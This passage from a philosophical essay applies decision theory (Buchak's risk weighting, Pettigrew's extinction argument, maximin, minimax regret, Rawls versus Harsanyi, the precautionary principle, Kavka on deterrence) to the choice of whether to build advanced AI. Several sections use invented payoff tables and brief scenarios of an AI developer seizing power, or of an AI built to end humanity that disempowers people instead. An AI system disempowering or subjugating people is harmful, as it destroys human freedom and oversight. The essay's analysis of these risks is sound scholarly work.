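Some evidence for such theories comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak's formula can explain both. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2.24, and n is 2. The formula then gives the certain $1 million a value of 1 and the first lottery 0.992. It gives the 10% chance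 of $5 million a value of 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

Defenders of expected utility can answer that people who turn down a certain million and win nothing also feel regret, and that counting that regret as part of the outcome removes the puzzle. This may explain a lottery player's choices, but it is less relevant to a gamble on the far future, where there may be nobody left to regret it.

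Another objection is that risk-averse people can be certain to lose out. Suppose Sheila will make a second trip. The safe reserve again offers 49 species, but the risky one now offers 100 only if the migration has started, the reverse of the first trip. Choosing safely both times gives her 98 species, while taking both risks guarantees 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both trips in advance, she can judge them together and take both risks. If she doesn't know, her loss is no worse than that of someone who maximises expected utility, changes their mind when new evidence arrives, and ends up with a losing pair of bets. The reply seems adequate, but it means that cautious governments should assess related risks together.

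### A quiet end or a long gamble

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to the whole human future. He aims the argument at longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should largely determine what we do now, and especially at those who judge a future by its total happiness minus total misery. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), which contains an early statement of the argument, explains that philosophers discuss a wonderful future and extinction at length but say much less about a future of enslavement and misery.

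He reduces the possible futures to four. In the best, about 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number suffer for just as long, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. The middling future covers everything from a billion mediocre years to a thousand excellent ones. In the fourth, humanity dies out within a century. One unit of utility is a year of life as happy as those in the best future.

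A donor can do nothing, give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that works for painless extinction, or give to a "Happy Future Fund" that works for a long and happy future. Both charities are imaginary. The last two columns show how a donation changes each probability, in units of one in 10 billion.

| Future | Utility | Chance if the donor does nothing | Quiet End | Happy Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
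| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | −2 | +3 |
| Middling | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | −2 | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | +6 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | −2 | +1 |

The Happy Future Fund makes the worst future slightly more likely because it may succeed in making the future long without making it happy. Pettigrew compares this with research in which virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them, at the risk of a leak. He thinks AI safety research might carry a similar risk, because describing the worst uses of AI could give bad actors a blueprint.

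By expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best. It adds three units of probability to the best future for every unit it adds to the worst, for an expected gain of about 2 billion happy years of life. The Quiet End Foundation makes things very slightly worse.

Moderate caution reverses this. When n is 1.5, the weight on the best future drops from one in a million to one in a billion, while the weight on the worst rises from one in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. The worst future therefore counts for more than the best, although it is a thousand times less likely. Donating to the Quiet End Foundation now raises the value of the prospect by about 3 billion units, and donating to the Happy Future Fund lowers it by about 1.5 billion. Pettigrew concludes that anyone with n above 1.5 should prefer donating to the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to donating to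 the Happy Future Fund.

He ends the paper hoping the argument is wrong, though he can't say where, and he doesn't present it as a plan of action. He thinks its existence casts doubt on the similar arguments that longtermists use. He later published a revised version as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024).

### How much depends on the numbers

The calculations in this section use Pettigrew's formula and figures but are not in his paper. They show that his ranking holds even with much less caution than n = 1.5. The Happy Future Fund adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, so it beats doing nothing only if extra probability of the best future gets at least a third as much weight as extra probability of the worst. If the best future has a one in a million chance, the ratio of the first weight to the second is about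 (10⁻⁶)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to a third when n is about 1.08. Someone that cautious would still want 47 certain species in exchange for Sheila's gamble.

The quiet end overtakes the Happy Future Fund even earlier, at about n = 1.04. The quiet end beats doing nothing with almost any risk aversion, because it lowers the probabilities of two futures of equal and opposite value by the same amount.

The result is less extreme if the best future is likely:

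| Starting chances of the best and worst futures | Quiet end overtakes the Happy Future Fund | Happy Future Fund falls below doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million, one in a billion | n ≈ 1.04 | n ≈ 1.08 |
| 50%, 10% | n ≈ 1.9 | n ≈ 2.9 |

Buchak considers an n of 2.9 unreasonably cautious, but not an n of 1.9. Raising the chance of the worst future from one in a billion to 10% weakens the argument for extinction here, because the best future is no longer so unlikely that the formula practically ignores it. This is a reason to distrust the formula for very small chances. People's choices between reserves or lotteries can show how they weigh a 50% chance, or perhaps a 1% chance, but tell us little about how they would or should weigh a chance of one in a million.

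The assumed effects of the donations matter even more. The Happy Future Fund adds one in 10 billion to the chance of long misery, the worst future, which makes it 10% more likely than before, while long happiness becomes only 0.03% more likely. If preventing extinction instead raised the chance of each other future in proportion to its current chance, nearly all the extra probability would go to the middling future, and the Happy Future Fund would beat doing nothing at every level of caution Buchak allows. Pettigrew's conclusion would return for n above about 1.5 if the middling future were worth well under 10¹⁰, which is a thousandth of the value he assumes.

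Pettigrew also considers changing the utilities, since art and science might make the best future better without anything comparable making the worst future worse. But when n is 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the best option only if the best future is about 600 times as good as the worst is bad. Counting digital minds wouldn't obviously help the case for the Fund, because they could suffer in the worst future as well as flourish in the best.

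### Whose caution should count

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse people. Pettigrew's second step extends it to everyone. He imagines eight mountaineers roped together below a dangerous stretch. The leader must decide quickly whether to go on and can't consult the others. If she falls, she will drag them down. All eight agree on how much reaching the summit and avoiding injury matter, but five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who make risky choices for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

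He averages the climbers' R functions, giving more weight to cautious ones. Suppose reaching the summit is worth 100, turning back 60 and injury 0, and the chance of success is 70%. Five climbers with n = 1 value the attempt at 70, and three with n = 2 value it at 49. A plain average gives about 62, so they should continue. If each cautious climber counts twice, the average is about 59, so they should turn back.

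Buchak's own **Risk Principle** is stricter. When you choose for another person, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew objects that this would forbid a risk even if there were only a one in a million chance that the person would refuse it. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous. He would apply the principle only where somebody might be harmed. If you are choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious companion, Budapest might be sure to be very good, while Bucharest could be either good or wonderful. Pettigrew thinks you do your companion no wrong by choosing Bucharest.

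Experiments suggest that most people are risk-averse, and Pettigrew expects that to remain true of future people. If so, even a donor who is comfortable with risk should choose cautiously on their behalf, and may have to choose a quiet end to humanity. Generations who lived in lasting comfort might evolve to be less risk-averse, but Pettigrew replies that they would be the lucky ones, and that people in the miserable future would have a stronger claim to a say.

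The same theory doesn't always favour extinction. According to Pettigrew, Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that people should prioritise preventing extinction over improving health now, but improving health now over raising the chance of a wonderful far future. She treated extinction as the bad outcome to avoid, whereas Pettigrew treats it as an escape from something worse.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count. Buchak regards such an attitude as a person's own judgement about how to pursue their aims. If it is only that, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for anyone else to adopt it, except when acting as that person's elected representative or legal proxy. A government choosing for its citizens might well fall under that exception, but a private company would not.

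Perhaps people's attitudes to risk instead reveal what is in their interest. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this conflicts with impartiality. Under one policy, Ann gets a small benefit for certain and Bob has a 1% chance of a large one. Under another, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2% chance of the small one. If Ann and Bob have the preferences in Allais's puzzle, both prefer the first policy. But the chances can be linked so that, whatever happens, both policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets them. An impartial official would have no reason to prefer either policy, and could hardly impose a burden on a third person to bring about the one that Ann and Bob want.

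They also explain the mountaineers case differently. Whatever the others' attitudes to risk, the leader should turn back because they have not agreed to a serious risk of injury. This explanation fits medical cases better, since a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agrees to it even if she doesn't know how cautious he generally is. The explanation removes much of the support for Pettigrew's weighting, though the leader still has a strong reason not to impose the danger.

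### People who may never exist

Respecting the attitudes of future people is harder still when a choice affects who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would have an even chance of being very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. If she waited until her stable thirties, she would have a different child, who would certainly be satisfied with life but would love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, since the cautious attitude supports waiting and the bold one supports taking the gamble.

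If she judges each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce, she gets another odd result. Suppose a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever they live. In a quiet suburb, the child would be slightly better off in either case but would grow up cautious, while in the city it would grow up bold. The bold child would rate the gamble of its life more highly, so by this method the couple should move to the city even though the child would be worse off there. If whole societies were judged this way, rulers could make a dangerous policy score better by bringing up their subjects to enjoy danger.

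Mogensen illustrates a related problem about adding up welfare across people in the working-paper version of *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022). Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, can either have a welfare of 5 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Each has an R function with n = 2, so each values the toss at only 11 × (1/2)² = 2.75 and would refuse it. But the toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so someone who adds up their welfare before considering risk should choose it.

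Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare before accounting for attitudes to risk. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk means respecting what each of them would choose, so the official should not flip the coin. But anyone who defers to those choices is no longer trying only to maximize total welfare, and so isn't one of the utilitarians Pettigrew meant to challenge.

Pettigrew answered in 2023 that only the R function has to be justifiable to the people affected, because morality already settles how good each outcome is. Mogensen replies that if only good outcomes mattered, there would be no moral reason to favour one reasonable R function over another. If the reason is instead respect for the people affected, it is hard to see why an official may choose an R function for their sake and then make a choice they all reject. Mogensen's reply seems right, and it weakens Pettigrew's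 second step more than his first, which concerned only the donor's own caution.

But Mogensen's alternative can't cover the far future. Someone who would exist in only one of Pettigrew's four futures has no level of welfare in the other three, so we can't calculate how she would value the whole gamble. Mogensen examines a repair that scores each possible population separately and then combines the scores. In his example, adding one more person with a life worth living to one of the outcomes lowers the score from 6.7 to about 4.6, which makes no sense.

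That leaves people who will exist whatever we choose, billions of whom are alive now. Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk is largely irrelevant to the long-run future. But if a decision about superintelligence could lead to people being subjugated within a few decades, many of the people it endangers already have attitudes to risk that the decision-makers could take into account.

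### If extinction is not an option

Someone may refuse on principle to work for extinction and still fear subjugation more than its probability alone would justify. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that she work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. However risk-averse she is, a given reduction in the chance of the worst future is better if it makes a middling or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

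Suppose we add a fourth charity to Pettigrew's example, one that moves two units of probability from the long miserable future to the middling one. This reduces the risk of misery by as much as the Quiet End Foundation does. On Pettigrew's figures, the new charity would always be better than the Quiet End Foundation. It would also be about as good as the Happy Future Fund by expected utility, and better for anyone even slightly risk-averse.

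Preventing permanent tyranny might be harder than that, and the danger could return later. But hastening extinction might not reduce the danger at all. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, with no accidental births. More realistic methods, such as war, engineered diseases or a reckless rush towards advanced AI, could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, an AI built to end humanity might disempower people without killing them, which could produce the outcome the cautious person most wanted to avoid.

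She still has to decide whether to gamble on a free future. Suppose again that a free future is worth 100 and the safe baseline 10. The table shows the highest risk of subjugation at which going ahead would still be justified. In the last two columns, going ahead has only a 30% chance of producing a free future, and any outcome other than freedom or subjugation is as good as the baseline.

| n | Freedom unless subjugation, which is worth −100 | 30% chance of freedom, subjugation worth −100 | 30% chance of freedom, subjugation worth −1,000 |
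|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 2.7% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 26% | 4% | 0.4% |
| About 2.6 | 21% | 1.4% | 0.15% |

If freedom is the likely result, even the maximum caution Buchak allows reduces the tolerable risk by only about half. If freedom is less likely, the same caution cuts the tolerable risk by more than 90%, mostly because it reduces the weight on freedom. In the middle column, the rough estimates of 2%, 8% and 17% for the risk of subjugation after building superintelligence are all low enough to justify going ahead when n is 1. When n is 1.5, 17% is too high. When n is 2, only 2% is acceptable, and at Buchak's limit none of the three is.

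People who use such a table should avoid counting their fear twice. Someone who values subjugation at −1,000 because she thinks it would be that bad can also give it extra weight for risk. But if she chose −1,000 because the possibility frightens her, the figure already includes her caution, and raising n as well would exaggerate it.

Risk aversion also doesn't always favour declining. The dangerous baseline considered earlier has a 20% chance of ending in subjugation, so going ahead at any lower risk is still better, whatever the value of n. In the case with a 30% chance of freedom and subjugation worth −100, the tolerable risk would be about 45% for someone with n = 1 and about 25% for someone with n = 2.

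Under the theory, gaining the power to prevent a disaster can even make a prospect worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will either both become dystopias, with a 30% chance, or both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With n = 2, the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so humanity would rather be extinct. If it dies out now, the other planet still faces the gamble, so this option is also worth −2. It would be worse to wait for a technology, with an even chance of working, that would let humanity prevent civilisation on the other planet before dying out itself.

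Waiting has a value of −15.5, even though it ought to help someone who considers the other planet's gamble unacceptable. It halves the chances of both utopia and dystopia there, but the weight on utopia falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, while the weight on dystopia falls only from 0.51 to 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to abandon Buchak's theory. It is at least a reason not to use the formula to overrule the simpler judgement that being able to stop a catastrophe is better than being unable to.

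## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Expected value calculations and Buchak's formula for risk aversion both require a probability for each outcome. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the published figures are little better than guesses. Someone who agrees still has to choose, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation since the 1940s.

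### Four rules

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It became prominent through the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. This seems too cautious, since the second option's worst outcome is only slightly worse and its best outcome is more than twice as good.

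**Minimax regret** is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. The option worth 7 or 6 has a largest possible regret of 8, because it could give 7 when the other would have given 15. The option worth 15 or 5 has a largest possible regret of only 1, because it could give 5 when the other would have given 6, so the rule favours it.

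**Hurwicz's rule** takes account of both the best and the worst case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz wrote in 1951. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express her optimism, and scores each option as

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome).

In the example, she should choose the option worth 15 or 5 if α is above one ninth. When α is 0, the rule is the same as maximin.

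The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a fourth rule in 1989, for people who can narrow the probabilities down to a range. It is to work out each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then **choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest**. Suppose the chance of the better result is between 40% and 90%. The lowest expected value is 9 for the option worth 15 or 5, and 6.4 for the other. The rule gives the same answer as maximin if the range runs from 0% to 100%, and the same answer as maximising expected value if the range contains a single probability.

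### The rules applied to the gamble

Suppose a country can go ahead with advanced AI, go slowly with checks such as independent audits, or decline. The payoffs are invented.

| | Power stays checked | The builder seizes power | Others build it anyway and seize power | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −100 | −20 | −100 | 110 |
| Go slowly with checks | 80 | −30 | −60 | −60 | 40 |
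| Decline | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 90 |

In the middle column, the country's own AI developer would seize power if it got the chance. Checks limit the damage, and declining to build advanced AI prevents it, because the developer then has nothing to seize power with. If the threat comes from abroad, a country with advanced AI of its own can resist, but one that declined is defenceless.

Maximin favours going slowly, since −60 is the least bad of the three worst outcomes. But if the government leaves out the possibility that others build the technology anyway, the worst outcomes are −100 for going ahead, −30 for going slowly and 10 for declining, so maximin favours declining. The choice of which dangers to include can therefore determine the decision, even though nobody has put a probability on any of them.

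Minimax regret favours going slowly whether or not the government includes the foreign threat. If power stays checked, going slowly gives 80 and going ahead gives 100, so going slowly has a regret of 20. Its regret is 40 if the builder seizes power and 40 if others do. Its largest regret is therefore 40, compared with 110 for going ahead and 90 for declining, and neither of those two figures depends on the foreign threat.

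Under Hurwicz's rule, going ahead scores 200α − 100, going slowly scores 140α − 60, and declining scores 110α − 100. Going ahead is best when α is above about 67%, and going slowly is best when it is below that. Without the foreign threat, declining is best when α is below about 36%, going slowly is best between 36% and 78%, and going ahead is best above 78%.

The agreement on going slowly depends on the payoffs. If going slowly left the country as exposed to foreign rivals as declining does, all three options would have a worst outcome of −100, and maximin would rank them equally.

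Each rule also ignores something that seems relevant. Under maximin, the choice would be the same if the free future were worth a million instead of 100. Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the extremes, so going ahead would score the same if its payoff against foreign rivals were 90 instead of −20.

Adding an option that nobody should choose can change which of the other options minimax regret selects. Suppose a general proposes bombing every foreign data centre, which would be worth 60 if others were about to seize power and −200 otherwise. Because 60 is now the best possible result against foreign rivals, the largest regret from going slowly rises to 120. The largest regret from going ahead is still 110, so the rule now selects going ahead. Bombing has a largest regret of 300, so the rule rejects it, and it seems absurd that a rejected option should change the choice between the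 others.

Maximin and minimax regret can even differ on which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a chemical might save. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover only with the chemical, recover without it, or die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water as −5. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because doing nothing risks a regret of 7 and adding it risks only 5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the lake might die even with the chemical, for a total of −17. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

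### Using a range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less extreme than maximin because it uses whatever people do know about the probabilities. The table below applies it to the country's choice. In each row, the chance of each seizure of power could be anything from zero to the stated limit, and if no seizure happens, power stays checked.

| Highest chance that the builder seizes power | Highest chance that others do | Go ahead | Go slowly | Decline |
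|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36 | 30 | −12 |
| 40% | 30% | −16 | −6 | −23 |

Going ahead has the highest guaranteed expected value when the limits on the probability are low, and going slowly does when they are higher. The government no longer needs an exact probability, but it must defend the limits, and critics who call 23% a guess could also call a limit of 20% or 40% a guess.

A well-known puzzle shows why someone might choose this way. *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* describes an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black. But most would also rather win it for drawing black or yellow than for drawing red or yellow. No single estimate fits both choices, because the first suggests fewer than 30 black balls and the second suggests more than 30.

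Under maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule, the bets in each pair are equally good. Maximising the lowest expected value explains the common choices. A bet on red has an expected value of $33, while the expected value of a bet on black could be as low as zero. A bet on black or yellow has an expected value of $67, while the expected value of a bet on red or yellow could be as low as $33.

Critics can object that a person who follows the rule reasons inconsistently, because she acts as if there were no black balls when she considers betting on black, and as if there were no yellow ones when she considers betting on red or yellow. She could answer that she has no opinion about how many balls are black and wants a bet that is acceptable whatever the number is. That aim is reasonable, though it reflects her caution more than the contents of the urn.

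*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this kind of pessimism from the risk aversion in Buchak's theory. People may lean towards unfavourable probabilities because they have no exact ones, or they may give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. A government could do both, but it would need a separate argument for each.

### Rawls against Harsanyi

John Rawls used maximin to work out what a just society would be like. He imagined people choosing their society's basic rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or interests. He argued that they would not gamble on a society that might enslave them, however well it treated everyone else. They would first secure equal basic liberties, and then accept economic inequality only if it made the worst-off as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle.

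Suppose 100 people can live in a free society where every life is worth 80, or in one where 95 people have lives worth 100 and five are slaves with lives worth −50. For someone with an equal chance of being any of them, the slave society has the higher expected value, at 92.5. The free society would have the higher expected value only if a slave's life were worth less than −300. Rawls's choosers would reject the slave society without calculating this threshold.

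The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls. He thought that people who did not know their place in society should assume an equal chance of having any place, and therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975), his review of Rawls's book, describes a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. Maximin would require her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash was and however much she wanted to go. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

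Harsanyi found the difference principle just as unreasonable. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient, because he is worse off. Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but argued that it does so only where expected utility gives much the same ones.

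Rawls recommended maximin only under special conditions, including that people have no good basis for judging the odds. Harsanyi's flight example is not a fair test of that view, because airlines have long safety records and the passenger can find out that crashes are rare. Harsanyi is right, though, that it would be unreasonable to let one outcome alone decide a choice when people have good reason to think it extremely unlikely. But even someone who cannot say whether the chance of subjugation is 2% or 20% may be confident that it is above one in a billion.

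Harsanyi's equal probabilities have a problem too, because the best option can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, even when nothing about the world changes. If each column in the country's table has a one in three chance, going slowly is best, with an expected value of about −3, against −7 for going ahead and −27 for declining. But the government could split the foreign threat into two possibilities, a seizure of power by a rival state and one by a foreign company. If all four possibilities then have an equal chance, going ahead is best, at −10 against −17.5 for going slowly.

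Moehler's *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) argues that the two men disagreed more about morality than about decision theory. Harsanyi's method treats everyone's welfare as interchangeable and adds it up, whereas Rawls wanted terms that each person could accept. If so, finding the correct rule for choosing under uncertainty would not settle the dispute. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the case for maximin unconvincing, but adds that maximising total welfare is only one of many rules that morality might require.

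Rawls's argument also doesn't fit the gamble exactly. In the slave society, five people are certain to be slaves, and the chooser doesn't know whether she will be one of them. If humanity gambles on advanced AI, the result could be that nobody is subjugated or that nearly everyone is. Someone could object to a society that is certain to enslave a few people and still accept a small risk of subjugation for everyone.

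### What people choose in experiments

Whether people would choose as Rawls predicted is partly an empirical question. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe experiments with groups of five people in Florida, Manitoba, Maryland and Poland. The groups discussed four ways of distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls proposed;
- make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi proposed;
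- maximise the average, but guarantee a minimum income;
- maximise the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Each group had to agree on one principle, which then determined the members' payments. In most of the experiments, members received their incomes at random, so they could not tell in advance which principle would benefit them.

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three quarters chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximise the average without a minimum, and one chose Rawls's principle. The guarantee was popular in all four places, including communist Poland. Seven groups failed to reach the unanimous decision they needed. All seven were in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly made groups vote after five minutes.

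Participants wanted to protect people from destitution but also to reward hard work. On average, the North American groups set the minimum at around $11,000 a year, slightly above the experiment's poverty line of $10,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that Rawls's reasons support insuring against calamity, not making the worst outcome as good as possible. A homeowner insures against fire so that she won't be left homeless, but she doesn't spend her whole income on improving the worst case.

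Participants do not seem to have chosen out of simple fear of risk. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987) reported the first results and also measured how willing participants were to gamble on lottery tickets. Those more willing to gamble were slightly more favourable to Rawls's principle, the opposite of what one would expect if people chose it out of caution.

Most of the groups rejected both maximin and pure averaging, which makes a guaranteed minimum an attractive rule for the gamble too, but it could exclude every option. The country would rule out any option that might end below some minimum, then choose the best of the rest. In the table, going slowly might end at −60 and the other two options at −100, so a minimum of −50 would rule out all three. The participants could always guarantee a minimum, whereas humanity may have no option that excludes subjugation.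 Their worst result was also only a small payment, so their choices are weak evidence about how people would weigh permanent servitude.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. Asbestos is one reason for its appeal. Regulators failed to restrict it until scientists had established that it caused lung disease, which was too late for many victims. Under the weak form of the principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a stronger version, which requires precautions and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

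The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) drew on Rawls's conditions to say when precaution should mean maximin. He thought four things had to be true:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

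Buying insurance fits these conditions reasonably well. The gamble on a free future fits some of them much better than others.

Estimates of the probabilities are uncertain, but forecasters have found some relevant evidence, such as the record of coups, and some can defend a range. If the range is narrow enough, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would make better use of that evidence than maximin.

How much people care about the gains depends on what they already have. A healthy person in a rich democracy might not care much about becoming ten times richer. A woman with an incurable disease, or a man living under a dictator, has much more to gain from a future of security and freedom. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. People who put freedom first may say this of mass subjugation, but then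 they must also say it of subjugation by a foreign rival.

That matters for the requirement about unacceptable outcomes. Maximin is attractive only when the option it selects has an acceptable worst case, as paying an insurance premium does. Going ahead might lead to mass subjugation, which nearly everyone would find unacceptable, but the best guaranteed result in the table is −60. If that is also unacceptable, the main reason for preferring maximin no longer applies.

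The requirement that threats be realistic excludes some of the more extreme possibilities, such as torment across the galaxy, which has no precedent. It does not exclude a seizure of power, which has many. But a realistic threat can still be unlikely. The philosopher David Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as precedent, coherence and explanatory power, and accepts that people may find a threat plausible while thinking it will almost certainly never happen. Under maximin, such a threat counts as much as a probable one. The same standard has to apply to the dangers of declining. A government that counts a coup by its own developer as realistic could hardly dismiss the chance that a foreign power builds the technology first.

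So the gamble meets Gardiner's conditions only for people who are fairly content with life as it is and who think declining is safe, and they can reasonably use maximin to reject it. Gardiner said that disputes about precaution over climate change are really about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and argues instead for the variety of practices that navigators use to keep ships safe.

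If declining is also dangerous, a strong precautionary principle rules out every option. Suppose a government may never choose an option that could plausibly end in mass subjugation. This rule forbids going ahead, because the builder might seize power, and declining, because others might. It forbids going slowly for both reasons. It also forbids doing nothing, since that amounts to declining. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help, because those who want to decline can't prove that their choice is safe either.

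In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) makes a similar criticism of the principle and proposes replacing it with her theory of risk aversion. Her theory would usually support strong precautions, though large enough downsides could outweigh their benefits. But it needs probabilities, so it cannot help someone who has none. The weak version of the principle avoids the contradiction because it never requires anyone to choose the safest-looking option. It would support audits of military AI despite uncertainty about coups, but would not settle whether to build superintelligence.

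### Kavka on Soviet domination and nuclear war

Russell and Hook had argued about whether Soviet rule would be worse than extinction. In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka assumed that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination and asked what the United States should do without reliable odds. The risk of nuclear war if it kept its nuclear weapons was smaller than the risk of Soviet domination if it gave them up.

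Kavka thought neither expected utility nor maximin suited this problem. Expected utility requires figures that nobody had. Maximin would require whichever policy avoided nuclear war, even if that policy made domination certain and the alternative carried only a tiny chance of war.

Kavka proposed a **disaster avoidance principle** instead. Under this principle, people should choose the option that makes a disaster least likely when they can rank the possible disasters by badness and by likelihood but cannot put trustworthy numbers on either. He restricted the principle to disasters of roughly the same order of magnitude whose chances are not close to equal. On this basis he concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

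An example with invented numbers shows why the restrictions are important. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 10% chance of Soviet domination. Kavka's principle favours deterrence. If war is a loss of 100 and domination a loss of 30, expected value agrees, because the expected losses are 2 and 3. But if domination is a loss of only 15, disarmament has the smaller expected loss, at 1.5. Because the chance of domination is five times the chance of war, Kavka's principle gives the wrong answer by the standard of expected value whenever war is more than five times as bad as domination.

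The philosopher Douglas Lackey took the opposite side, arguing in 1982 on utilitarian grounds that the United States should disarm even if the Soviet Union did not. In 1983 he answered Kavka and another critic in *Disarmament Revisited*. A utilitarian case for disarming has to count how much worse a nuclear war would be than tyranny, as well as how likely it is. Kavka restricts his principle to disasters of the same order of magnitude, so it would not apply to a choice between a war that ended humanity and a tyranny that lasted fifty years. The restriction is easier to satisfy if the tyranny would last forever.

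Expected utility has drawbacks here too. Ayres and Sandilya (1986) warn in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* that people who follow it formally may fail to prevent catastrophes they could have avoided at fairly low cost. The most they will pay for protection is proportional to the probability they assign to the catastrophe, so if they have to guess that probability and their guess is ten times too low, their spending limit will also be ten times too low.

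Kavka's problem resembles the gamble. In both, either policy could end in disaster, the odds are unreliable, and nobody can repeat the choice enough times for good and bad luck to even out. Both also involve a rival who might dominate the world if one side holds back. The resemblance is closest for a government that thinks declining the gamble would probably hand the technology to a dictator.

To apply Kavka's principle to the country's table, the government has to decide what counts as a disaster. If it counts anything below −50, going ahead is disastrous only if the builder seizes power, while going slowly and declining are disastrous only if others seize it. The principle then favours going ahead if others are clearly more likely than the builder to seize power. If the builder is more likely to do so, it favours the other two options equally. A government that also counted −30 as a disaster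 would have to reject going slowly, whoever was more likely to seize power.

The government therefore has to know which danger is more likely. Kavka thought people could rank the chances of war and domination but not measure them. With AI, people disagree even about the ranking. Amodei fears that holding back would help authoritarian states, while others think the companies and governments now leading the race are the greater threat. Going ahead also carries a risk of extinction, so the same policy might lead to either of Kavka's two disasters.

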